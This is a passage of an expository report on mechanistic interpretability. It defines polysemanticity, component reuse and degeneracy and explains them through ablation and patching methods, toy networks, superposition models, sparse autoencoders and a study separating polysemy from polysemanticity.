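# Polysemanticity, component reuse and degeneracy: three relations between the parts of a neural network and what they do

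## Units, features, circuits and tasks, and three ways they fail to match one to one

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. They look for parts inside the network and work out what each one contributes. A neural network is a large arithmetical function whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on examples. No programmer writes down the steps it carries out, so researchers have to recover them afterwards. This would go fastest if each part had exactly one job and shared it with no other part, but researchers have found three departures from that pattern. A single part may respond to several unrelated things, which they call polysemanticity. A single mechanism may serve several tasks, which they call component reuse. Several different mechanisms may each be enough to produce the same behaviour,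 which they call degeneracy, a term already used in biology.

Polysemanticity, component reuse and degeneracy relate different things, and a network can show any one of them without the other two. They are easy to confuse because each pairs one thing with many.

### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each activation (output number) from the neurons in the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied neuron by neuron in *Zoom In* (2020), that function is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 has an activation of 2 if it receives 3 and 4, and 0 if it receives 1 and 4.

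Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes it as a shared communication channel. Two sorts of component read from the channel and add their outputs back into it. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: for each token it computes weights over the other tokens available to it, and adds to the token's vector a weighted blend of what those positions hold. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately. With some rescaling steps left out, the stream at position t after one layer is

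r_new(t) = r_old(t) + a₁(t) + … + a_H(t) + m(t)

where a₁ to a_H are the outputs of the layer's H attention heads and m is the output of its MLP. Since everything adds into the same vector, a component can pick up what any earlier component wrote, however many layers lie between them.

Some heads have functions that can be described in a few words. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that particular heads in BERT, an early language model, link verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners with accuracy above 75%, according to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). The well-known induction head works with a second head to continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the pair raises the score of B.

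A neuron or a head is a *unit*, meaning a part that the architecture itself picks out. Anyone with the network's blueprint can list its units. A *feature* is something else, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a sentence is in French. No blueprint lists the features, and claims about them are hypotheses. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, model features as directions in activation space, the space with one axis for every neuron in a layer. If features are present to degrees x₁, x₂ and so on, and have directions W₁, W₂ and so on, the layer's activation vector is

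x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). When only that feature is present, with strength 5, the neurons' activations are 3 and 4, so the two neurons represent the feature together. A researcher can read a feature off a single neuron only when the feature's direction lies along an axis, as (1, 0) does.

Individual axes are worth studying only where something in the architecture acts on them one at a time, as the ReLU does. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could scramble the axes of a word embedding, the vector a language model first assigns to each token, and undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, without changing the model's behavior. So although it makes sense to ask how many features a neuron responds to, it makes little sense to ask this of a single coordinate of a word embedding.

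The parts of a network rarely act alone, so it helps to draw the network as a graph, with each head and each MLP layer as a node and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. A *circuit* is a piece of that graph. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the subgraph causally responsible for a specific behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more cautiously, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The second definition is better here because "the subgraph" assumes there is only one, and degeneracy is the case where there are several. In this report, a circuit is therefore a subgraph that suffices for a behaviour to some stated degree.

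A *task* is a set of inputs with a rule for the correct output. For example, the inputs could be sentences that stop before the verb, and the rule could be that the verb must agree with its subject. The network's *behaviour* on the task is the pattern of outputs it actually gives, including mistakes.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a unit matters for a task, researchers interfere with it and watch the output. The blunt way is *ablation*: overwrite the unit's activation with something uninformative and see what breaks. *Activation patching* is more selective, because it overwrites the activation with the value that the same unit takes on a different, carefully chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

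1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation with the value saved from the Louvre run.
3. Measure how far the scores of the possible next words have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

The two prompts share a language, a grammatical form and a type of question. A unit that tracks only those shared properties has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it does almost nothing. Patching a unit that carries the identity of the landmark changes the answer. Ablating a unit could disturb the answer whether the unit tracks the language, the grammatical form, the type of question or the landmark, and the researcher would not know which. However, patching finds only the units that handle the difference between the two chosen prompts.

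The direction of the patch matters too. The clean prompt is the one on which the model shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. *Noising* puts corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the patched units are necessary to keep the behaviour. *Denoising* puts clean values into a corrupted run and tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

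Ablation also requires choosing what to write in place of the activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists the options in use: zeros, the unit's average over a dataset, or its value on some other input. Zeros and averages can both push a network into states that no real input would produce. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, a combination that never occurs. Researchers judge a circuit's *faithfulness* by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. Seth and colleagues note that a different ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

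### The hope of one part for one job

Elhage and colleagues begin from an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would fire for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. They report that some neurons in real networks come close to this ideal, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. The equivalent ideal for circuits is that each task has its own circuit, which performs no other task. Researchers often write as if this were true. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that papers refer to "the induction circuit" in the singular.

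Polysemanticity is one way that units and features fail to match one to one. Let F(u) be the set of features to which a unit u responds. The unit is polysemantic if F(u) contains several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they checked that it was not responding to a subtle resemblance between cats and cars. A neuron in the same network that responds to dog heads facing either left or right is not polysemantic, because these are two views of the same thing. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

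Component reuse breaks the one-to-one match between circuits and tasks. T(c) is the set of tasks in which c, a circuit or a single unit, performs the same operation, and c is reused if T(c) has more than one member. The operation is c's working, and the purpose it serves in a given task is its use. For example, a head that copies an earlier word to the current position may help to finish a repeated name in a novel and a repeated variable in a computer program. Its working is copying in both tasks. Researchers have looked for reuse among the heads that complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

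To define degeneracy, let C(b) be the set of structurally different circuits in one network that are each sufficient for a behaviour b. Then b is degenerate if C(b) has more than one member. Backup heads, which take over when a researcher ablates the head that normally does the job, are a possible example. The definition needs two restrictions. First, the circuits must not be interchangeable copies of each other, which would be redundancy. Second, only circuits with no unnecessary components count, because otherwise adding an idle neuron to any sufficient circuit would produce a second one. The second restriction is stricter than common practice. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set of components that does the job.

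Polysemanticity concerns what a unit represents, whereas reuse and degeneracy concern what a mechanism does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that interpretability researchers adopt philosophers' terms for both representations and mechanisms. The vehicle of a representation is the internal thing that carries information, such as a neuron or a direction, and its content is the outside condition it represents. The paper criticises researchers for using "feature" to mean both vehicles and contents. A polysemantic neuron is one vehicle with several contents. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. Reuse and degeneracy can be defined without mentioning content. A mechanism is reused if its activity contributes to several phenomena, and a behaviour is degenerate if several mechanisms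 could produce it.

### A network with three parts

A made-up network shows how the relations appear in ablation experiments. It has three parts that can be ablated, P, Q and R. The rest of the network, which stays intact, supplies their inputs and turns the residual stream into a choice of next word.

P is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. Q is an MLP neuron that raises the score of "Prize" after the words "Nobel Peace", an association fixed in its weights during training. Heimersheim and Nanda also use a neuron like this in an invented example. R is a head that detects an instruction to answer in capitals and writes a "use capitals" signal into the stream.

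Task 1 is to finish the phrase "Nobel Peace" in a text that has already mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize. P can copy the missing word from the earlier mention, and Q can supply it from memory, so the network succeeds if either P or Q is intact. In task 2, the text contains an arbitrary pair of words such as "velvet tractor", then an instruction to use capitals, then "velvet" again. The correct answer is "TRACTOR". Q has no stored association between the two words, so the network can't find the answer without P. Without R, it gives the word in lowercase. Task 2 therefore needs both P and R.

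| Parts ablated | Task 1 (P or Q) | Task 2 (P and R) |
|---|---|---|
| None | succeeds | succeeds |
| P | succeeds | fails |
| Q | succeeds | succeeds |
| R | succeeds | fails |
| P and Q | fails | fails |
| P and R | succeeds | fails |
| Q and R | succeeds | fails |

Task 1 survives every single ablation. A researcher who removed one part at a time would therefore conclude that none of the three matters for task 1, and would assign P and R to task 2 and Q to neither task. Only ablating P and Q together corrects the mistake. Mueller illustrates the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either child had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one cause at a time would suggest that neither throw mattered. Testing combinations of parts avoids this error, but the number of tests grows quickly.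 A network with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and far more triples.

Denoising can reveal the same thing with less work. It starts from a corrupted run, in which P, Q and R all carry useless values, and restores one part at a time. Restoring either P or Q alone brings task 1 back. No single part brings task 2 back, although noising found P and R immediately. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule in terms of logic gates. Noising recovers all the inputs of an AND gate but misses inputs of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

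Their analysis also distinguishes the parts that are enough for a task from the parts one must remove to stop it, a distinction that the word "circuit" tends to obscure. For task 1, the smallest sufficient circuits are {P} and {Q}, and the smallest set whose removal stops the behaviour is {P, Q}. For task 2, the smallest sufficient circuit is {P, R}, and removing either {P} or {R} is enough to stop the behaviour. If a researcher shows that {P} performs task 1 on its own and looks no further, the circuit is faithful but the account of the network is incomplete, because it omits {Q}.

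The toy network has degeneracy, since task 1 has two sufficient circuits. It also has component reuse, since P takes part in both tasks and copies in both. The table alone shows that Q is not an interchangeable copy of P. If it were, Q could have stood in for P on task 2, and ablating P would have left task 2 unharmed. The results for task 1 could not have settled this by themselves, because two identical heads would have produced the same column. The table is weaker evidence of reuse. It shows that P contributes to both tasks, but it would also be consistent with P copying a word in one and doing something quite different in the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that in real circuits, shared components do not guarantee identical computation, and different components do not by themselves prove that the mechanisms differ. Showing reuse in the strict sense requires examining what P computes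 in each task.

Dividing outcomes into "succeeds" and "fails" is also an idealisation. Chen and colleagues describe a third gate, the ADDER, in which each input contributes part of the output, so removing one input weakens the output without destroying it. Mueller thinks causes in neural networks usually combine this way, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous causes fully masking one another in a large language model. When effects are graded, a researcher has to choose a threshold for success, and whether P alone "suffices" may depend on that threshold.

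### Adding polysemanticity, and taking the relations apart

P would be polysemantic if, besides responding to repeated words, it also produced a strong output at every semicolon in computer code, because semicolons have nothing to do with repeated words. Every entry in the ablation table would stay the same, because no prompt in task 1 or task 2 contains a semicolon.

Repeating all the ablations on both tasks would not reveal the change. A researcher could find it by running the network on a wide range of text, including code, and recording when P is active. But a list of the inputs that activate P would not show that task 2 depends on P, or that Q can compensate for the loss of P on task 1. The change could affect performance on other prompts. If a semicolon appeared in a task 2 prompt, the extra output might interfere with the copied word. If the network used the semicolon response in a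 third task, P would contribute to three tasks, but its part in the third would not be another case of reuse, because responding to semicolons is a different operation from copying.

The three relations are logically independent, because in the same network each can be removed without affecting the other two. Removing P's response to semicolons makes it no longer polysemantic. Deleting Q makes task 1 no longer degenerate, since {P} is then the only circuit for it. Replacing task 2 with a task that R can perform without P, such as repeating the current word in capitals, ends the reuse, since P then serves a single task. These three changes can be made in any combination, which gives eight possible networks.

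Three of the eight combinations show one relation alone. The network has only polysemanticity when the semicolon response is present, Q is deleted and task 2 is replaced, because P responds to two unrelated properties but serves one task, and each task has one circuit. It has only reuse when there is no semicolon response, no Q and the original task 2, because P responds to one property but copies words for two tasks, each of which has a single circuit. It has only degeneracy when Q is present, there is no semicolon response and task 2 is replaced, because task 1 has two different sufficient circuits, while every unit responds to one property and serves one task. The network has all three relations, with P involved in each, when all the switches are on, and it has the hoped-for match of one part to one job when they are all off.

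Evidence for one relation is therefore not, by logic alone, evidence for another. Trained networks might still tend to show them together. For instance, pressure to fit a lot into a limited number of neurons could conceivably encourage both polysemanticity and component reuse. Finding out whether it does requires first measuring each relation separately.

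## One unit, many unrelated features: polysemanticity and its possible causes

Polysemanticity is an observation about what a single neuron responds to. Superposition is a hypothesis about its cause, and concerns the geometry of a whole layer, in which features outnumber dimensions and their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the two, calling superposition one explanation for polysemantic neurons. The two are still easy to confuse because, as *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts, researchers introduced the superposition hypothesis to explain polysemanticity.

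### The term, and the trouble with "unrelated"

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues about "multifaceted" neurons, which fire for many types of feature. These types may be related. For example, a neuron for grocery shops might respond to both shopfronts and shelves of vegetables. The 2022 paper reserves the word "polysemantic" for neurons whose features are unrelated, and notes that the supplementary material of the 2016 paper contains one. In 2017 Olah and colleagues helped to popularise the idea with a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. They published their better-known example, a neuron that responds to cats and the fronts of cars, in 2020.

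Whether two features are unrelated depends on what counts as a feature, which Elhage and colleagues found hard to define. They consider three options. If any function of the input counts, then "cat or car" is a single feature, a neuron that responds to both has only that feature, and no neuron is polysemantic. If only properties that people understand count, the answer depends on what the researcher knows. A neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would fire when the gas got hotter and also when two separate gases mixed, and someone who had never heard of entropy might list these as two unrelated features. For most of their paper, they have the third option in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. On this view, cat faces and car fronts are different features if a bigger image classifier would give each its own neuron. They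 concede that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how large the network would have to be.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) drops the requirement that the concepts be unrelated, and counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is salient for more than one concept. For each class of text in a dataset, the study selects the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations, then compares these sets across classes. On IMDB film reviews, the sets for positive and negative reviews overlap by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for two random sets of that size. But a neuron that responds to any mention of actors could appear in both sets without mixing unrelated concepts, because both classes consist of film reviews.

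Lists of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can also mislead. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found coherent patterns among the top inputs for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. A pattern in such a list is therefore weak evidence about how the network represents anything.

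### How a layer can hold more features than dimensions

Superposition relies on features being sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Most sentences don't mention Martin Luther King, and most patches of an image don't contain a dog's head. If a layer had a separate dimension for every such feature, nearly all its dimensions would be unused on any given input. Sharing dimensions between features reduces the number of dimensions needed but causes *interference*, where the presence of one feature changes the readouts for features that overlap with it.

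Elhage and colleagues built a small network to find out whether training would produce such an arrangement. The network compresses n feature values, x, into m numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild the original values:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The network recovers the feature by taking the inner product of h with W_i, adding a bias b_i and applying the ReLU. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, giving more weight to errors on important features.

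Suppose there are five features, A to E, and two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but five can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. If every direction has length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and features two steps apart by cos 144° = −0.81. When A alone is present, with strength 1, the readouts before the ReLU are 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The ReLU sets the two negative errors to zero, and a negative bias can remove the two errors of 0.31. If the directions have length 1.2 and each bias is −0.45, the final readout is about 1 for A and 0 for the other features.

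| Feature | A present: before ReLU | A present: after ReLU | A present: longer directions, bias and ReLU | A and C present: longer directions, bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

The bias also shrinks real signals. With these settings, A at strength 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and below about 0.31 it disappears. The last column shows a worse problem. When A and C are present together, the network outputs B, which is absent, and neither A nor C. The arrangement is still useful when features are sparse, because they rarely occur together. If each feature is independently present on 5% of inputs, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only about 2% contain two or more.

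Training produces these arrangements when the features are sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in directions at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented the four most important ones as two antipodal pairs, which are pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never represents more features than it has dimensions, because the interference always increases the loss by more than the extra features reduce it.

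In the toy models, the arrangement of features also depends on which ones occur together. Features that never appear on the same input tend to end up in opposite directions, while features that usually appear together get directions at right angles if there is room. If large networks behave the same way, a polysemantic neuron will tend to combine features that rarely appear on the same input.

A smaller example shows how much depends on the nonlinearity. Shi and colleagues store two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). This is correct whenever at most one feature is present. When both are present they cancel, and the decoder reports neither. That happens with probability p², so the share of each feature's variance that the decoder explains is

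R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which is 0.99 for p = 0.01 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder estimates f₁ as p + h/2. With p = 0.01, its estimate is 0.51 when only f₁ is present and −0.49 when only f₂ is present, although the correct answer in the second case is 0. It explains exactly half the variance, however rare the features are. One dimension can therefore carry two sparse features for a network that reads them through a ReLU, but not for a network that reads them linearly. This is a warning for researchers who use linear probes (linear decoders trained to detect a named property), because a poor score doesn't show that the feature is missing.

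The alternative to sharing is to store f₁ perfectly and always report f₂ as absent. This gives an expected squared error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared code. For p = 0.01, the shared code reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

The overlaps in the pentagon are large because five directions share only two dimensions. For d directions of equal length in m dimensions, the Welch bound says that the largest overlap is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). This is 0.61 for five directions in two dimensions, but only 0.03 for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. A lower bound doesn't show that such small overlaps are achievable, but Elhage and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The network also has to recover the features when several are present. Shi and colleagues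 report that if up to k features are present at once, a single linear map that handles every combination needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². A decoder that searches for a sparse set of features consistent with h can work with a width roughly proportional to k.

When a layer uses superposition to represent more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature, because every represented feature must affect at least one neuron. The pentagon doesn't show this well, since nothing in the toy network's compressed layer acts on the layer's two axes separately, so the pentagon can rotate freely without changing the output.

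It is harder to establish whether superposition is common in large networks, because nobody has a list of their features. In 2025 work reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues got round this by treating each token in a language model's vocabulary as a feature. In a toy model with a lot of superposition, the error falls in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows. In open-weight language models it fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, which is close. However, they analysed only the final step, in which a model scores the possible next tokens, and not the intermediate layers, where researchers find polysemantic neurons.

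### What sparse autoencoders are for

If features are in superposition, studying neurons one at a time will never separate them, so researchers need to find the feature directions instead. The mathematics of compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements, suggests that this is sometimes possible. In 2018 Arora and colleagues did something similar with word embeddings. Assuming a model of how text arises, they showed that the vector for a word with several senses is approximately a weighted sum of one vector per sense, with more weight on the more common senses. They recovered the sense vectors by looking for a sparse decomposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes this work as an early appearance of the modern idea of superposition.

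A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to decompose another network's activations into a sparse combination of features. It maps the activation vector h to a much longer vector, z = ReLU(Eh + c), and then reconstructs h as Dz. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most entries of z at zero. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and the corresponding entry of z estimates how strongly that feature is present. Researchers hope that cat faces and car fronts will have separate entries in z even when they share a neuron in the original network. The original network does not change. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* notes that sparse autoencoders help disentangle its representations without removing the superposition.

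An autoencoder with thousands of entries that people can interpret does not prove that the layer was in superposition. The designer chooses the length of the list z, so it would be longer than h even if the layer represented only a few features. Good scores on the usual tests also don't show that the autoencoder has found the right directions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. On several tests, these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones.

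### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Neurons can respond to several features even when the layer has enough dimensions for all of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features. If each feature's direction lies along one neuron's axis, each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each feature changes both neurons, and a researcher who studied the neurons separately would call them both polysemantic. The two directions are still at right angles, so the network can read either feature by taking an inner product with its direction. The other feature contributes nothing to the result, so the network doesn't need a ReLU to remove interference.

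In the pentagon, by contrast, no rotation removes the interference. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlaps between feature directions, which stay the same when the directions rotate together.

A ReLU neuron's output can't be negative, so the second feature, (−0.71, 0.71), can lower the first neuron's activation only if something else has already raised it. A nonlinearity on each neuron also encourages the features to line up with the axes. Training might still leave them at an angle because misalignment may mostly cause errors on inputs that contain both features. If such inputs are rare, the pressure to correct it could be too weak to matter.

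A neuron may also look polysemantic because a computation combines its inputs in a way the researcher doesn't expect. Suppose that a network has to multiply x by y. A ReLU layer can't multiply directly, but

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

so the network can compute x + y and x − y, approximate the square of each with a series of straight lines, and subtract. One of its neurons might compute ReLU(x + y − 4). This neuron fires when x is 5 and y is 0, and also when x is 0 and y is 5. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would conclude that it responds to two separate features. There are only two quantities here and two dimensions, so there is no superposition. One could also deny that there is any polysemanticity, on the grounds that the neuron responds to a single feature, x + y. The example brings back the problem of deciding what the features are.

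Polysemanticity can also arise by chance. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the project, explains how. The network resembles the one Elhage and colleagues used, but it has at least as many neurons as features, and each training input contains exactly one feature. The researchers also added a penalty on the size of the hidden activations, which pushes small weights to zero and makes individual axes matter.

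At the start of training the weights are random, so every feature has a weak connection to every neuron. The larger connections then grow while the penalty eliminates the smaller ones, until each feature relies on one neuron, usually the neuron to which it had the strongest connection at the start. With m neurons, the probability that two given features start out with the same strongest neuron is 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output tells them apart, so there is no error for training to correct and the neuron stays polysemantic. Opposite signs occur half the time. Since n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

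n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments covered this range of widths, and their results matched the formula well.

The result depends on the artificial training data. Two features that never occur together can be represented with opposite signs on one neuron without interfering, but they would cancel if they did occur together. One commenter on the report predicted that the polysemanticity would shrink greatly, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes appeared on the same input. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They also acknowledged that the penalty they used is uncommon in practice.

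Whether incidental polysemanticity is a form of superposition depends on the definition. The two features that share a neuron point in exactly opposite directions, so they overlap completely, but a ReLU decoder can still recover both. This satisfies Shi and colleagues' formal definition, which requires overlap and recovery but not more features than dimensions. They use a second measure, the number of recoverable features per dimension, to identify layers with more recoverable features than dimensions. The more common definition does require more features than dimensions, so it excludes a layer with more neurons than features.

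The two causes need different remedies. Widening a layer until it has one neuron per feature would remove the need for superposition, but incidental polysemanticity would persist until the layer had roughly n² neurons for n features, or about 65,000 in the example with 256 features. The report also describes a remedy that adds fewer neurons, which is to duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise and continue training, in the hope that each copy will keep one of the features.

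However, modestly widening a layer can't show which cause is responsible. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Kong and colleagues split neurons into sparser ones while keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On Boolean logic tasks, measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose. Superposition would explain the fall in polysemanticity, since the features had more room, but the formula n²/4m also predicts fewer polysemantic neurons in a wider layer.

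### One word with two meanings

Some apparent polysemanticity may be an error of measurement. A neuron that fires for "bank" both in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers seems to respond to two unrelated concepts, but it may simply respond to the word. If so, it has one feature, the word form, and it isn't polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to find out how much of the overlap that researchers attribute to superposition comes from shared words. They compared pairs of sentences of four kinds:

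| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (money) and a synonym | "bank" (money) and an unrelated word |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa selected 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different senses. They recorded MLP neuron activations at the word in question and measured how similar they were within each pair.

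Similarity followed the same order in all nine models in the study, which range from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Pairs that shared both word and meaning were the most similar, followed by pairs that shared only the word, pairs that shared only the meaning, and pairs that shared neither. In LLaMA-2-70B, for instance, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for two words with one meaning.

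To compare the two effects, Ait Hou and Hwa take the difference between these middle conditions and divide it by the difference between the highest and lowest conditions. The resulting ratio, R, is positive when a shared word matters more than a shared meaning. It falls from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, and it averages 0.45 in LLaMA-2-70B. R is not the fraction of the similarity that comes from the word. If a shared word adds a to the similarity and a shared meaning adds b, and the two effects simply add up, as the study's checks suggest, then

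R = (a − b)/(a + b)

and the word's share is (1 + R)/2. That gives about 87% in GPT-2's first layer and 65% in its last.

A large effect in the first layer is unsurprising, because two sentences with the same word have the same token embedding at that position, and the residual stream carries it into the layer. When Ait Hou and Hwa calculated the ratio from GPT-2's embeddings alone, they got 0.71, only slightly less than in the first layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, the ratio was lower in the first layer than in the embeddings. The effect in later layers is more informative, because by then the network has been able to use the context.

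Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-blind if it responds about equally to both senses of a word. A simple classifier using only the activations of sense-blind neurons in GPT-2 detected the word form about 85% of the time but identified the sense only 42% of the time. With neurons that distinguish the senses, it identified the sense 91% of the time. For neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form.

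That figure applies only to inputs with ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for the effect, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer of GPT-2 lost the label, and the average across layers was 10.4%. They consider this estimate conservative because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors of each word. Even so, roughly nine in ten of the flagged neurons remained polysemantic after the correction, and the experiment does not show why.

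Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem. Between 18% and 36% of the autoencoder features that were active for ambiguous words were sense-blind, meaning that they didn't distinguish between two meanings of a word. On GPT-2, an autoencoder with four times as many entries did little better. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret these features as representations of word form, but a feature can fail to distinguish a word's meanings without representing the word. Their main example fires for 232 different ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't be identifying any one of those words.

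### Why the cause matters

Separating the observation of polysemanticity from the hypothesis of superposition matters because a method that works for one cause of polysemanticity may fail for another. For example, researchers who study disentangled representations usually assume that a few underlying variables generated the data, far fewer than the network has dimensions. Such a method could find the rotation that aligns two perpendicular features with two neurons, but it could not align five features in a plane with separate neurons, because the plane has only two axes. A researcher who uses "superposition" as a synonym for polysemanticity might see the method succeed in the first case and claim to have solved the second. Treating the terms as synonyms also makes the theory of superposition harder to criticize, since every new polysemantic neuron then seems to confirm it.

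Still, superposition may well account for a large part of the polysemanticity in language models. The rotated features and the multiplication circuit are theoretical constructions, the incidental mechanism comes from toy networks, and none of them has a worked example from a large language model. It is unclear what a convincing example would involve. To rule out superposition, a researcher would have to show that a layer represents no more features than it has dimensions, which requires a complete list of its features. Proving superposition is also hard. As Shi and colleagues explain, it takes evidence that more features than dimensions can be recovered from the layer, and labels for neurons provide neither the number of features nor their directions.

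In a 2024 review cited by Shi and colleagues, Bereska and Gavves consider rotation, redundancy caused by noise in training, and superposition as competing explanations for polysemanticity, and adopt superposition as a working hypothesis. The toy models show that limited capacity can lead a network to share dimensions among features. But according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each proposed cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

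## One circuit, many tasks: component reuse

A neuron that responds to only one feature could still serve many tasks. For example, a curve detector in an image classifier might help to recognise wheels, cups and faces. It would have one *working*, detecting curves, and three *uses*.

The philosopher Vincent Bergeron drew this distinction between working and use in 2007, and Michael Anderson adopted it in 2010 for his theory of the brain. The distinction also separates reuse from polysemanticity, because a neuron that fires for cat faces and car fronts is polysemantic even if it has only one use, such as telling photographs from drawings.

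Whether an attention head counts as reused depends on how one describes what it does. Every head adds a vector to the residual stream, so under that broad description every head is reused. Under a description as narrow as "copies the name Mary", a head does something different whenever the name is John. A useful description lets a researcher predict what the head will do in a task they have not yet examined. Researchers can therefore test a claim of reuse by working out what a head does in one task, predicting what it will do in another, and checking the prediction.

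### Two adders where one would do

Early tests found evidence against reuse. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks on a two-part task and froze the weights. To find the weights each part needed, they then learned a mask that keeps or removes each weight, with a penalty for each one kept.

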